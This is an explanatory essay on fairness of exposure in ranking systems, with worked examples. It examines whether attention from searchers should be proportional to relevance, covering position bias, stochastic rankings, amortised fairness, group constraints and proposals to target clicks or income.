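# Equal opportunity and merit in fair ranking: should exposure be proportional to relevance?

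## How rankings distribute attention, and the case for distributing it by merit

Fair ranking is a field of computer science that studies how search engines, job sites, marketplaces and music services order their results, and how that order affects the people and things listed. A ranking system takes a query, scores each candidate item, such as a job applicant, hotel, song, seller or web page, and lists the items from highest score to lowest. The searcher is the person who chooses from the list, such as an employer or a shopper. For decades engineers judged rankings only by how useful they were to searchers, which made sense when the items were library books.

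Many of the items being ranked, such as job applicants, now have a stake in where they are placed. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on employers' software for sifting applications, treats matching candidates to jobs as fundamentally a ranking problem. The software returns an ordered shortlist rather than a separate yes or no for each person, and recruiters give the top of the shortlist a disproportionate share of their attention. The leading proposal for dividing that attention fairly is to make it proportional to merit, which in practice means relevance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, call this kind of fairness "a central notion in fair ranking", although they propose a replacement for it.

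### Relevance and the Probability Ranking Principle

Relevance is how well an item serves the searcher's need. Two employers who type the same query may want different people, so researchers often express relevance as the share of searchers who would find the item relevant. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an applicant a relevance of 0.77 if 77% of the employers who issue the query would find that applicant relevant. A real system has only an estimate of this number, called the relevance score, which may be wrong. We assume for now that the score is correct.

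The standard way to use the scores is to follow the Probability Ranking Principle and sort the items by estimated probability of relevance, highest first. A short argument shows why this serves searchers best. Suppose each position has a weight equal to the share of searchers who look at it, and the weights fall from the top of the list to the bottom. The sum of each item's relevance times the weight of its position is the number of relevant items a searcher can expect to see, which is a natural measure of the list's usefulness.

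Suppose an item with relevance q has a position with weight a, above an item with higher relevance p in a position with smaller weight b. Together they contribute qa + pb. Swapping them changes this to pa + qb, a gain of (p − q)(a − b), which is positive because p > q and a > b. Every list that is out of order contains a pair like this, so a series of swaps can sort it, and each swap makes it more useful. This holds for any weights that fall with position.

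The argument assumes that a list's value is the sum of its items' values. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (IR is information retrieval, the study of search systems), identified the principle's main difficulty as treating each document independently of the rest. Ten near-copies of one excellent article could fill the first ten places, and a searcher would gain little from the last nine. Where items do not duplicate each other, the principle is hard to improve on. It has a close parallel in economics. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, modelled travellers for whom scrolling down a list of hotels takes effort, and proved that in this model ordering the hotels by their utility to consumers maximises consumer welfare.

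### Position bias and exposure

The falling weights in the swap argument represent position bias, the tendency of searchers to look more at higher positions regardless of what is there. Ordinary click records cannot establish how strong this bias is, because good items tend to be at the top and clicks there could reflect quality, position or both. To measure the bias, researchers have to break the link between quality and position.

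In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students who were using Google to answer ten questions. The students viewed the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. In a second round, the researchers secretly switched the top two results for some students. On 36 of the pages these students saw, judges rated the second summary as more relevant than the first. The students clicked on only the first link 10 times and only the second 7 times. When the first summary was more relevant, those counts were 15 and 1, so the students did respond to relevance, but they also favored the higher-ranked link. The sample was tiny, with usable eye-tracking data for only five students in the switched condition. Still, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues describe the same bias among college students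 in *In Google we trust*. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018) repeated that study with 25 participants in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* and found that position still influenced viewing more than relevance did.

Much more data comes from the travel site Expedia, which showed some users hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of them in random order. Hotels randomly placed in the top five were about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those in 21st place or lower. That is a big difference, given that the average hotel in these data had only about a 4% chance of being clicked. (The true rates were lower, because Expedia released only searches with at least one click.) Greminger, using the same experiment, estimated that each further place down the list lowered a hotel's chance of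 a click by about 0.19 percentage points on average. Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Position on Expedia therefore seems to matter because it gets a hotel looked at, whereas the Google students appear to have taken rank itself as a sign of quality.

To reason about fairness, researchers quantify this tendency by giving each position a weight. The usual weight is 1/log2(1 + position), which comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality. It gives the first position 1, the second 0.631, the third 0.5 and the sixth 0.356. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the standard choices. The curve is conventional rather than measured, and a platform can substitute its own estimates. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018)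 uses a much steeper curve in some experiments, where attention halves with each position and falls to zero after the fifth.

An item's exposure is the attention it can expect to get. For each position, multiply the probability that the system puts the item there by the weight of the position, then add up the products:

exposure of item i = P(i, 1) × v(1) + P(i, 2) × v(2) + … + P(i, n) × v(n)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that item i lands in position j, v(j) is the weight of position j, and n is the number of positions. If the system always shows the same list, one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so an item's exposure is just the weight of its position. The probabilities matter when the system uses a stochastic ranking, meaning it draws the list at random from a chosen distribution. If a coin toss decides which of two applicants comes first, each has an exposure of half of 1 plus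 half of 0.631, or 0.815.

### Six applicants for one job

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six people who want a job as a software engineer, three men and three women. Every man is slightly more relevant than every woman. Sorting by relevance produces this list:

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.631 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.500 |
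| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.431 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.356 |

The men's mean relevance is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76, a gap of about 4%. The men's mean exposure is 0.710 and the women's is 0.391, so the women get 45% less. Singh and Joachims write "30% less exposure", but the 45% here is calculated from the relevances and weights they give. The 45% figure is consistent with their later calculation on a nearly identical set of applicants, in which the men get 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. With the steeper weights of Biega and colleagues, the women on the same list would get 89% less exposure than the men.

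Nobody in the example treated women differently from men; the system only sorted six relevance scores. Singh and Joachims grant that the women's slightly lower scores might reflect prejudice among a few employers, but they set that possibility aside. The gap in attention arises because each position on the list gets a fixed amount of attention, however close the items are in relevance. If the site shows every employer the same list, the same three women come last every time.

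Employers, meanwhile, gain very little from the strict order, even though it decides who gets most of the attention. Under the same weights, reversing the list, which produces the worst possible order, would make it only 1.6% less useful to them.

A lottery can fix this, but a fixed list can't, because somebody always has to come fourth. Suppose the site shows the men first 53% of the time and the women first 47%, keeping the order within each group. Mean exposure is then 0.561 for the men and 0.540 for the women, the same ratio as 0.79 to 0.76, and the list becomes about half a per cent less useful to employers.

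Singh and Joachims showed how to find the best lottery in general. Exposure and usefulness both depend only on the table of probabilities P(i, j), in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can find the most useful table that meets a given fairness condition. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over ordinary lists produces that table. For the six applicants, the best lottery that makes the two groups' exposure proportional to their relevance mixes three lists. The site can tie the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the candidates in the same order. Biega and colleagues achieve a similar result without a lottery. They reorder each new list to account for the attention each item has already had, so that the totals even out over a series of searches.

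### The argument for proportional exposure

The two teams worked independently and published in the same year, and each acknowledges the other's paper as parallel work. Singh and Joachims, at Cornell, compared groups such as men and women, while Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, at two Max Planck institutes in Germany, compared individuals. Both teams propose that exposure should be proportional to relevance, but Singh and Joachims offer this as one of several conditions that a platform might impose, and expect the right one to vary with the application. Biega and colleagues make the explicitly normative claim that attention ought to be proportional to worthiness.

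Neither paper sets out its reasoning as a numbered argument. Put together from what they and later authors say, the case runs as follows.

1. Exposure is an opportunity.
2. Opportunities of this kind should go by merit, as equality of opportunity demands.
3. Going by merit means going in proportion to merit.
4. Merit, in a ranking, is relevance.
5. The system's relevance scores track relevance well enough, and equally well for every group.

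Therefore an item's exposure should be proportional to its relevance score.

Singh and Joachims come close to stating the first premise explicitly when they call exposure "an opportunity" in the caption to their picture of the six applicants. They connect position in a ranking with an applicant's chance of an interview, a host's ability to rent out a home and a writer's chance of finding readers. Li and colleagues also describe exposure as the opportunity that a ranking allocates to item providers.

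For the second premise, Singh and Joachims list "equal opportunity" among their paper's keywords and present the six applicants as an example of allocating economic opportunity fairly. *Fair Ranking with Biased Data*, a set of slides by Singh, Yadav and colleagues from the same research group, includes merit in its definition of a fair ranking policy, which "allocates exposure to items based on merit". Biega and colleagues appeal to distributive justice, the ethics of sharing out goods, and treat searchers' attention as the good to be shared.

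Biega and colleagues are also the clearest source for the third premise. They borrow the idea of equity from economics and psychology, where it means that what people get out should be proportional to what they put in. The argument needs this premise because the Probability Ranking Principle also gives more attention to items with more merit. The six applicants are already in perfect order of relevance, so people can object to the list on grounds of merit only if they think merit determines the size of each share of attention as well as the order of the shares.

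The fourth premise supplies a measure that a computer can use. Biega and colleagues call relevance "a proxy for worthiness" in a given search, and treat the system's predicted score as the best available stand-in.

Both papers largely take the accuracy of the scores for granted. Biega and colleagues assume that scores are proportional to true relevance, because a vast literature already works on aligning the two. Singh and Joachims assume that the true relevances are known, but note that in practice a platform must estimate them and that the estimates may be biased. The fifth premise includes the words "equally well for every group" because the conclusion is about scores, while the earlier premises are about merit. If a system's scores were too low for women but not for men, exposure proportional to score would give women less than exposure proportional to relevance, and the first four premises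 would then count against the rule.

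## What it means for exposure to be proportional to merit

To apply the rule that exposure should be proportional to relevance, a platform has to decide whether to compare individuals or groups, and whether to judge each ranking separately or a long series of them together. The two 2018 papers differ on these choices, and the same list can satisfy one paper's rule and violate the other's. We still assume that the relevance scores are correct.

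### Comparing individuals

Biega and colleagues start with a single ranking. It offers what they call equity of attention if attention divided by relevance comes out the same for every item:

attention(i) / relevance(i) = attention(k) / relevance(k), for every pair of items i and k

A single ranking is unlikely to make attention proportional to relevance, because attention falls with position at a rate that doesn't depend on the relevance scores. "Equity of Attention" therefore defines amortised fairness over a series of rankings, requiring the ratio of total attention to total relevance to be the same for every item. This lets a later ranking make up for an earlier one. A stochastic ranking can meet the same condition on average, with expected exposure in place of attention.

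The condition fixes how much each item is due. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022), in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, write the target as

exposure due to i = total exposure × relevance(i) / total relevance

For the six applicants, the relevances add up to 4.65 and the position weights to 3.305, so each unit of relevance earns 0.711 units of exposure. The man with relevance 0.80 is due 0.569, and the woman with 0.75 is due 0.533. The sorted list gives them 1.000 and 0.356. (These figures, and the other worked figures below that name no source, are calculated here from the definitions.)

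*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) points out in a footnote that when exposure is amortised over different queries, a system could make up for an item's missing exposure by showing it in searches where it does not belong, because only the totals count. For example, a guitar teacher who got too little exposure in searches for guitar lessons could get the rest in searches for piano lessons, and the totals would still match. For this reason, Diaz and colleagues, who include Biega, measure exposure separately for each query.

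### Comparing groups

Singh and Joachims apply the same ratio to group averages:

mean exposure of group A / mean relevance of group A = mean exposure of group B / mean relevance of group B

They call this the disparate treatment constraint. The name comes from research that treats a recommendation like a medical treatment, with the user's click or purchase as its effect. To measure how far a ranking departs from the constraint, they divide one side of the equation by the other. The result is 1 for a fair ranking, compared with about 1.75 for the sorted applicants above. They also define a version of the constraint that makes clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to relevance.

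For the six applicants, the individual targets average 0.561 for the men and 0.540 for the women, so they satisfy the group constraint too. Whenever every item's exposure is the same multiple of its relevance, each group's average exposure is also that multiple of its average relevance. The converse is false, because a group can have the right average exposure even when that exposure is wrongly divided among its members.

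### Two rules that are easy to confuse with proportionality

Demographic parity of exposure requires the groups' mean exposures to be equal, whatever their relevance. Singh and Joachims include it in their framework as the simplest constraint a platform could impose. For the six applicants, it hardly differs from proportionality because the groups are almost equally relevant. To show how the two rules can differ, Singh and Joachims lower the women's relevances to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and set the men's at 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. The parity rule still produces the same lottery as before, so roughly every second applicant in the ranking is now someone almost no employer wants. By the linear measure of usefulness from the swap argument, the lottery is about 21% less useful to employers than sorting by relevance.

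Biega and colleagues propose an individual counterpart, equality of attention, which gives everyone the same share. They treat it as the special case of their own rule in which everyone is equally relevant. They suggest using it when a platform suspects its scores are biased and cannot correct them, or when there is no query, as with a list of election candidates on an information site.

Diaz and colleagues propose a different principle, equal expected exposure, under which items with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure for a given query. Grades are the coarse labels that human judges assign, such as "relevant" and "not relevant". The ideal system draws at random from all the lists that put higher grades above lower ones, so each item's target exposure is the average weight of the positions its grade occupies. The principle doesn't specify how much more exposure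 a better grade should get than a worse one. That gap depends on the position weights and the number of items in each grade.

The exposure each applicant is due then depends heavily on how finely the judges grade. If all six applicants count as relevant, each is due an exposure of 0.551. If every difference of 0.01 is a separate grade, the original sorted list is already ideal, and the women have no grounds for complaint.

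| Rule | Men's mean exposure | Women's mean exposure | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.710 | 0.391 | none |
| Proportional, by group | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.40% |
| Proportional, by individual | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.73% |
| Demographic parity | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.43% |
| Equal expected exposure, one grade | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.78% |

The last column assumes the most useful lottery that each rule permits. All the costs are tiny here because the applicants are so alike.

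### Finding the best lottery

Singh and Joachims find that lottery with the linear program mentioned earlier. Its unknowns are the probabilities P(i, j), 36 of them for six applicants, and it maximises expected usefulness,

sum over all i and j of relevance(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

subject to the condition that every row and column of the table of probabilities adds up to 1 (mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic). The fairness rule adds one more equation. It is linear in the unknowns, since mean exposure is a weighted sum of the probabilities and the mean relevances are known constants. For the individual form, the platform treats each item as a group of one and adds an equation for all but one of them.

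The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition then extracts actual lists from the table, one at a time:

1. Find an ordinary list that uses only placements with a probability above zero.
2. Give that list a weight equal to the smallest probability it uses.
3. Subtract that weight from every placement in the list.
4. Repeat until the table is empty.

Each round empties at least one cell, so the procedure ends. The weights add up to 1, and the site shows each list with a probability equal to its weight. For n items, the lottery needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 lists, which is 26 for six applicants.

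This method is exact but slow. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, timed it on web-search queries with fewer than 100 items. On a laptop, the linear program took 2.1 seconds on average and the decomposition another 29 seconds, far too long for a search engine. Their own method skips the table of probabilities and works directly with the exposures that a mixture of lists can produce. It took about half a second in total and needs at most n lists. Heuss and colleagues extended the original method to sites that show only the top few results, where most candidates get no place.

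A lottery is fair only on average, and it can take many draws to get close to that average. Ten coin tosses, for example, produce exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, an applicant whose job attracts ten searches may get too little exposure by chance. Kletti and colleagues, who give the coin example, recommend showing the lists in a planned rotation that stays close to the right proportions throughout. In their experiments, exposure converged to its targets faster this way than with random draws.

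### Repaying attention debts

Biega and colleagues track each item's attention and relevance across a series of rankings instead of randomizing the order. They scale attention and relevance so that each sums to one in every ranking, then keep a running total of both for each item. The difference between an item's two totals is how much more or less attention it has received than its relevance warrants.

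Suppose an employer sees the six applicants in sorted order. The first man receives 0.303 of the attention against a due share of 0.172, a surplus of 0.131. The last woman receives 0.108 against 0.161, so the system owes her 0.053. When the next employer searches, the system picks the order that makes the new totals match as closely as possible, by minimising

sum over all items of | attention so far + attention now − relevance so far − relevance now |

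With no other condition, reversing the list would be an optimal choice for this second search. But reversing a list can greatly reduce its quality when the items differ more in relevance, so the system also has to respect a quality floor. Biega and colleagues measure quality as the list's discounted cumulative gain divided by that of the sorted list, and require it to be at least a chosen number θ. The system can only reorder ties if θ is 1, and can choose any order if θ is 0. It finds the order by solving an integer linear program, which makes a yes-or-no choice about putting each item in each place. Large sites have too many items for this, so the system considers only 100 candidates at a time, including enough of the most relevant items to guarantee the floor, plus those with the largest debts.

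They tested the system on artificial data and on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, which had between 1,728 and 4,529 listings each, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. The main runs repeated the same search 20,000 times, and the first place received all the attention, as on a service like Uber that shows one match. When listings were sorted by rating, unfairness, the sum above, grew by the same amount with every search. With no quality floor, the system kept unfairness from growing significantly, and unfairness fell almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn at the top.

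The floor, θ, made a large difference. On artificial data in which relevance fell steadily down the list, θ had to be below 0.8 for the system to be fairer than sorting by relevance. When relevance fell exponentially and the first place got all the attention, any θ of 0.5 or more ruled out every change, so the system only sorted. It did far better on the same data when attention was spread over five places and fell exponentially, because sorting already made attention nearly proportional to relevance.

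The Airbnb results were more encouraging, especially when the series cycled through seven different ratings, such as cleanliness and location. Even the strictest floor worked well. But guests' ratings bunch near the top of the scale, so many listings were tied, and reordering tied listings does not lower ranking quality. On a fourth dataset, built from question-and-answer sites, each author appeared in few rankings, and evening out the totals took longer.

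The experiments involved no guests or hosts. They assumed a curve for attention, and they measured unfairness with the same quantity that the system was built to minimise. They are good evidence that a platform can track exposure against relevance, and that how much ranking quality is lost depends heavily on how similar the items are. They don't show whether hosts would earn fairer incomes or whether guests would notice the reordering.

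### When no ranking can satisfy the rule

Suppose three items have relevances 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the three places in the ranking provide 2.131 units of exposure in total. In proportion to relevance, the first item should get 2.131 × 1.0 / 1.2, or 1.78 units, and the other two should get 0.18 each. But the top place provides only 1 unit, so the first item falls far short of its share even if the site ranks it first in every search. The other two items then average 0.565 units each, because they fill the remaining two places.

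In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims (2019) themselves say that the proportional rule is infeasible "for many queries" and that both 2018 papers share this problem.

Kletti and colleagues give an exact test of whether exposure can be made proportional to merit. When the exposures due are sorted from largest to smallest, the largest must be no more than the weight of the first place, the two largest together no more than the first two weights combined, and so on down the list, with the totals equal. The six applicants pass easily. With the standard weights and a page of ten results, though, the last place gets 6.4% of all exposure. An item less than about 64% as relevant as the average item on the page is due less than that, so one such item is enough to make exact proportionality impossible.

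Whether exposure can be proportional to merit depends on the position weights. If searchers look only at the first position, the site can divide attention in any proportion by rotating items through it. A steeper drop in attention down the page therefore makes exposure in a sorted list more unequal, but it also makes the proportional rule easier to satisfy. Leaving low-merit items off the page also helps, because they then get no exposure.

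Two published methods avoid impossible targets. Kletti and colleagues mix the proportional targets with equal shares, using only as much of the equal shares as is needed to make the result achievable. In the three-item example, the mixture has to be 73% equal shares, and the targets become 1, 0.565 and 0.565. The best item is ten times as relevant as each of the others and gets 1.8 times the exposure. The second method, equal expected exposure, would give the same three targets. Its targets are always achievable because they are averages over real lists.

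Singh and Joachims replace the equation with an inequality, under which an item with more merit must not get more exposure per unit of merit than an item with less. In their paper, merit can be any chosen function of relevance, such as its square. The three-item list satisfies the inequality as long as the two weaker items take turns. The inequality is a much weaker requirement than the equation. A completely random order always satisfies it, and so does a list sorted from worst to best, since neither gives better items too much exposure. Singh and Joachims rely on maximizing usefulness to move good items up, and use the inequality only to stop those items from getting more exposure than their merit warrants. This addresses the complaint about the six applicants, but it no longer requires exposure to be proportional to merit.

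### How the group form can treat equals unequally

Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their group constraint leaves a steep drop in exposure within each group, the same drop they consider unfair between groups. The constraint can also give different exposure to two items with identical relevance. Suppose group A has items with relevances 0.8 and 0.6, group B has items with relevances 0.6 and 0.4, and there are four places. The groups' mean relevances are 0.7 and 0.5, so B is due five twelfths of the exposure, or 1.067 units out of 2.562.

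| Item | Relevance | Exposure under the group form | Exposure due individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.43 |

The ranges cover every solution that is as useful as possible to searchers. One such solution shows A's 0.8 item, then B's 0.6, A's 0.6 and B's 0.4, and swaps the last two in 8% of searches. In all of these solutions, B's 0.6 item gets about 27% more exposure than A's 0.6 item.

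We can check this by adding a bonus of 0.2 to the score of each B item. This bonus is just large enough for the program to give B its quota. With it, A's 0.8 item ties with B's 0.6 item, and A's 0.6 item ties with B's 0.4 item. Every optimal solution is a mixture of lists that place the first pair above the second, so A's 0.6 item never rises above third place and B's 0.6 item never falls below second.

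Without the constraint, the site could toss a coin between the two 0.6 items and give each 0.565. The group rule takes exposure from A's item because its group already has a strong member at the top, and gives it to B's item because its group is short of its quota. Neither reason has anything to do with the merit of the two items. (The individual form would treat them alike, although it narrowly fails the feasibility test here: the weakest item is due 0.427 and the last place provides 0.431.)

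The original six applicants show the same effect more strongly. Under the most useful lottery that meets the group constraint, the best man and the best woman share the top two places, the next pair share the middle two, and the last pair share the bottom two. The third man, with relevance 0.78, gets at most 0.387 units of exposure, while the first woman, with relevance 0.77, gets at least 0.631. A platform can avoid this by adding constraints for more and smaller groups, as Singh and Joachims suggest, until it reaches the individual form. Merit alone does not give a reason to care about groups, so anyone who supports the group form for its own sake needs another reason.

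### The rule in work of 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues call proportional exposure the most commonly used fairness metric in current online ranking algorithms. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) uses exposure proportional to relevance, for items or for groups, as its example of exposure-based fairness. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) divides the measures for individual items into those based on exposure alone and those that also include relevance.

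Researchers also build the rule into training. Oosterhuis and colleagues include it among the goals that their ranking models can learn, by penalising the squared difference between two items' exposure-to-relevance ratios. An item with zero relevance would mean dividing by zero, so they also offer a version that multiplies instead:

(exposure(i) × relevance(k) − exposure(k) × relevance(i))²

Li and colleagues score unfairness with the same expression, applied to totals over many rankings.

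"Fair exposure" does not always mean proportional exposure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, cite Singh and Joachims as a source for equal exposure between groups, and train a model to equalise average group exposure within the top results. This fairness condition is demographic parity, which does not depend on relevance. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, list proportional exposure as one of several principles, alongside parity between groups and priority for whoever is worst off. In the work they review, "merit" may mean relevance or the size of a provider's catalogue, so proportional exposure can reward very different things. They also show that two systems with similar total unfairness can differ in whether the inequality is between groups or within them.

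Other recent papers propose replacing the rule. Li and colleagues want providers' income, rather than their exposure, to be proportional to relevance. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) describes an existing method for platforms that match users with each other, which gives under-exposed users a bonus that grows until their exposure catches up with their merit. The paper argues that users do not stay on a platform simply because their exposure has reached a fair target, and proposes ranking them to keep them there instead.

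## Whether exposure is the opportunity that matters

The case for proportional exposure starts by treating exposure as an opportunity, but people want exposure for what it can lead to. A job applicant wants an interview and then the job, and a restaurant owner wants diners. Several steps separate the ranking from those results, and an item can do well at one step and badly at the next.

On a hiring site, exposure covers only whether an employer looks at an applicant's entry in a list. The employer must then choose the applicant, by opening the profile or offering an interview, before a job and a wage can follow.

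The opportunity that a site owes the people it ranks must be attention or the chance of being chosen, or perhaps income for sellers who make many small sales. The choice among these changes what the ranking should look like. Being shown isn't enough, since a site also shows the applicant in 200th place. The site can't owe every applicant the job, because there may be only one vacancy and the employer decides who fills it.

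### Making clicks proportional to relevance

Singh and Joachims wrote a version of their rule for being chosen, which they call the disparate impact constraint. They assume that a searcher clicks on an item after looking at it and finding it relevant:

probability of a click on item i = exposure(i) × relevance(i)

The constraint then requires clicks, rather than exposure, to be proportional to relevance across groups:

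mean clicks of group A / mean relevance of group A = mean clicks of group B / mean relevance of group B

Their reason is that clicks and purchases reflect a ranking's economic effect more directly than exposure does. When the six applicants appear in sorted order, the women get 45% less exposure than the men and 47% fewer clicks. The lottery that made exposure proportional, with the men first 53% of the time, still gives the men slightly too many clicks. Putting the men first half the time instead makes clicks almost exactly proportional.

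Applied to individuals, the constraint has an odd consequence. Dividing an item's clicks by its relevance cancels the relevance:

clicks(i) / relevance(i) = exposure(i) × relevance(i) / relevance(i) = exposure(i)

Clicks are therefore proportional to relevance only if every item gets the same exposure. This is why Singh and Joachims doubt that the constraint makes sense for individuals "unless we rank items uniformly at random".

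Suppose two applicants have relevances of 0.8 and 0.6. Proportional exposure gives them 0.932 and 0.699 units of exposure, which produce 0.746 and 0.419 expected clicks. The first applicant is a third more relevant but gets 78% more clicks. If a coin toss decides the order, each gets 0.815 units of exposure, and their expected clicks are 0.652 and 0.489, in the same ratio as their relevances.

In this model, proportional exposure makes clicks proportional to the square of relevance, because merit counts once when the site decides whom employers see and again when employers decide whom to pick. Someone who thinks that being chosen is the real opportunity, and that it should be proportional to merit, has to reject proportional exposure and accept a random order, which would be a terrible way to rank items of very different quality. We think this is a good reason not to apply proportionality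 to clicks, but it also means that the argument for proportional exposure depends on treating attention, rather than being chosen, as the opportunity that should be proportional to merit.

Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, also argue that the name of Singh and Joachims' disparate impact constraint is misleading. In discrimination law, disparate impact is when a neutral-looking rule produces worse results for one group. The legal definition, they argue, depends only on how far outcomes depart from statistical parity, meaning equal rates of good outcomes for each group. Statistical parity leaves out relevance on purpose, in case past bias has affected how people measure it. Singh and Joachims' constraint includes relevance, so a group with lower relevance is still due fewer clicks. Zehlike and colleagues would call it another version of the disparate treatment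 constraint. A platform that satisfied it could still have a large disparate impact in the legal sense.

Zehlike and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zehlike and others, which argued that discrimination rulings have so far dealt with actual unfair decisions and not with "softer" disadvantages such as reduced visibility in a ranking. Visibility has mattered in competition law, however. Singh and Joachims cite the European Union's antitrust fine on Google as an example of a dispute over the fair allocation of exposure.

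### When employers have preferences of their own

The click model assumes that everyone who is seen is judged fairly. *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field by Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), lists the possibility of unfair judgement among several things that models of exposure leave out. A longer version of the paper gives an example with six workers, three from a red group and three from a blue group. Two employers each see a list of three workers, and the three places get attention of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One list has a red worker above two blue workers, and the other has a blue worker above two red workers, so each group gets exactly 1 unit of exposure in total.

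But the employer who sees the blue worker ranked first discriminates against blue workers, so he or she skips that worker and treats the two red workers as if they were first and second. The red group now gets 1.5 units of real attention and the blue group gets 0.4, although the ranking still satisfies the exposure rule.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how much this matters. They had 1,079 people act as employers and choose among candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers. The study covered three jobs (shopping, event staffing and moving help) and three ways of ordering the candidates: TaskRabbit's own ranking, a random order and a fair ranking algorithm called Det-Greedy. In some lists they swapped the candidates' genders, which helps separate the effect of gender from that of the rest of the profile.

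Det-Greedy, an algorithm from LinkedIn, sets a minimum and a maximum number of candidates from each group at every point in the list. If a group is below its minimum, the algorithm adds that group's best-scoring candidate. Otherwise it adds the best-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum. According to Zehlike and colleagues, a live test at LinkedIn found that this approach significantly improved gender representation at the top of the results without lowering the performance measures, though representation measures only who was shown.

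Participants playing employers generally chose more candidates from the under-represented group when the fair ranking moved those candidates up. The size of the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles. It was weaker where employers had a persistent preference for one gender, as in moving work. Presumably a higher place also does little for a candidate whose profile compares badly with the others on the page.

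This study suggests that fairer exposure often leads to fairer choices, but only in part, and it is the most direct evidence here on that question. One important limit is that no one was really hiring, so the participants had nothing to lose from a bad or unfair choice. Another is that Det-Greedy is designed for representation rather than exposure proportional to relevance, so the results show the effect of moving people up a list but don't test the proportional rule itself.

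### When the same exposure is worth different amounts

Even without prejudice, a unit of exposure can be worth more to one item than to another. Timing is the clearest case. In an example from the longer version of *Fair ranking*, two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. A site gives the top place 0.6 units of exposure and the second place 0.4. It ranks one agency first now and the other first later, so each ends up with 1 unit. But by the later ranking, readers' interest in the event has halved. If we weight exposure by interest, the agency ranked first initially gets 0.8 units and the other gets 0.7.

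This complicates amortised fairness, in which a platform makes up for missed exposure in later rankings. If the later exposure comes after the news is old, or after an employer has filled the vacancy, it is worth less than the exposure it replaces.

Exposure can also spill over from one item to another. In another of the review's examples, a shop recommends five products equally often, giving each 20% of the exposure. Each product's page links to two similar products, and a fifth of visitors follow these links. Two products that are linked from many of the other pages end up with 24% each, while one that is linked from none of them ends up with 16%.

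Patro and colleagues add that early exposure can compound, because clicks and sales raise an item's later position and attract more buyers. The position weights are also uncertain, since images, summaries and changes in page layout affect where people look. A rule that allocates exposure to items can also fail to account for the people behind them, because a seller who lists the same product twice can receive two shares of exposure.

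The proposal by Li and colleagues to make income proportional to relevance would allow for these differences in value. By income they mean any measurable benefit that a provider gets from the ranking, such as orders or revenue. They calculate it as

income of item i = exposure(i) × income per unit of exposure(i)

and add it up over a series of rankings. The income per unit of exposure can change with time, place or market conditions. For example, a restaurant gains more from appearing to nearby users at lunchtime than in the middle of the afternoon.

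If each item's income per unit of exposure stays constant, their rule implies that

exposure due to i is proportional to relevance(i) / income per unit of exposure(i)

The disparate impact constraint for individuals is the special case in which "income" is clicks. Each unit of exposure then yields clicks equal to the item's relevance, so every item is due the same exposure.

The formula also shows a problem with making income the goal. Suppose two equally relevant restaurants get the same number of orders per view, but one earns half as much because its prices are lower. Income fairness would give the cheaper restaurant twice the exposure. It would do the same for a restaurant that earned half as much because the site kept showing it in the afternoon. Correcting for the afternoon placement seems fair, since the site caused the difference, but correcting for lower prices seems much harder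 to defend, because the restaurant chose them. A platform would need to know why incomes differ, which the formula doesn't take into account.

Li and colleagues tested their ranking algorithm on web-search data, which contain no incomes. They therefore took income patterns from 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 products in an online shop, and assigned them arbitrarily to web documents. Over 10,000 rankings, their algorithm produced less income unfairness than the alternatives. They had adapted the competing fairness methods to target fair income too, so the experiment shows which method makes incomes fairest when the platform already knows how much income exposure brings, but not how unequal real providers' incomes would be under proportional exposure.

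*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* studies a different outcome, user retention, with data from a large Japanese dating platform. Users with few matches were much more likely to leave within the next month, and the first few matches made the most difference. Proportional exposure gives the most exposure to the most popular users, who may already have plenty of matches. The paper concludes that fairness is "at best, a heuristic proxy for retention".

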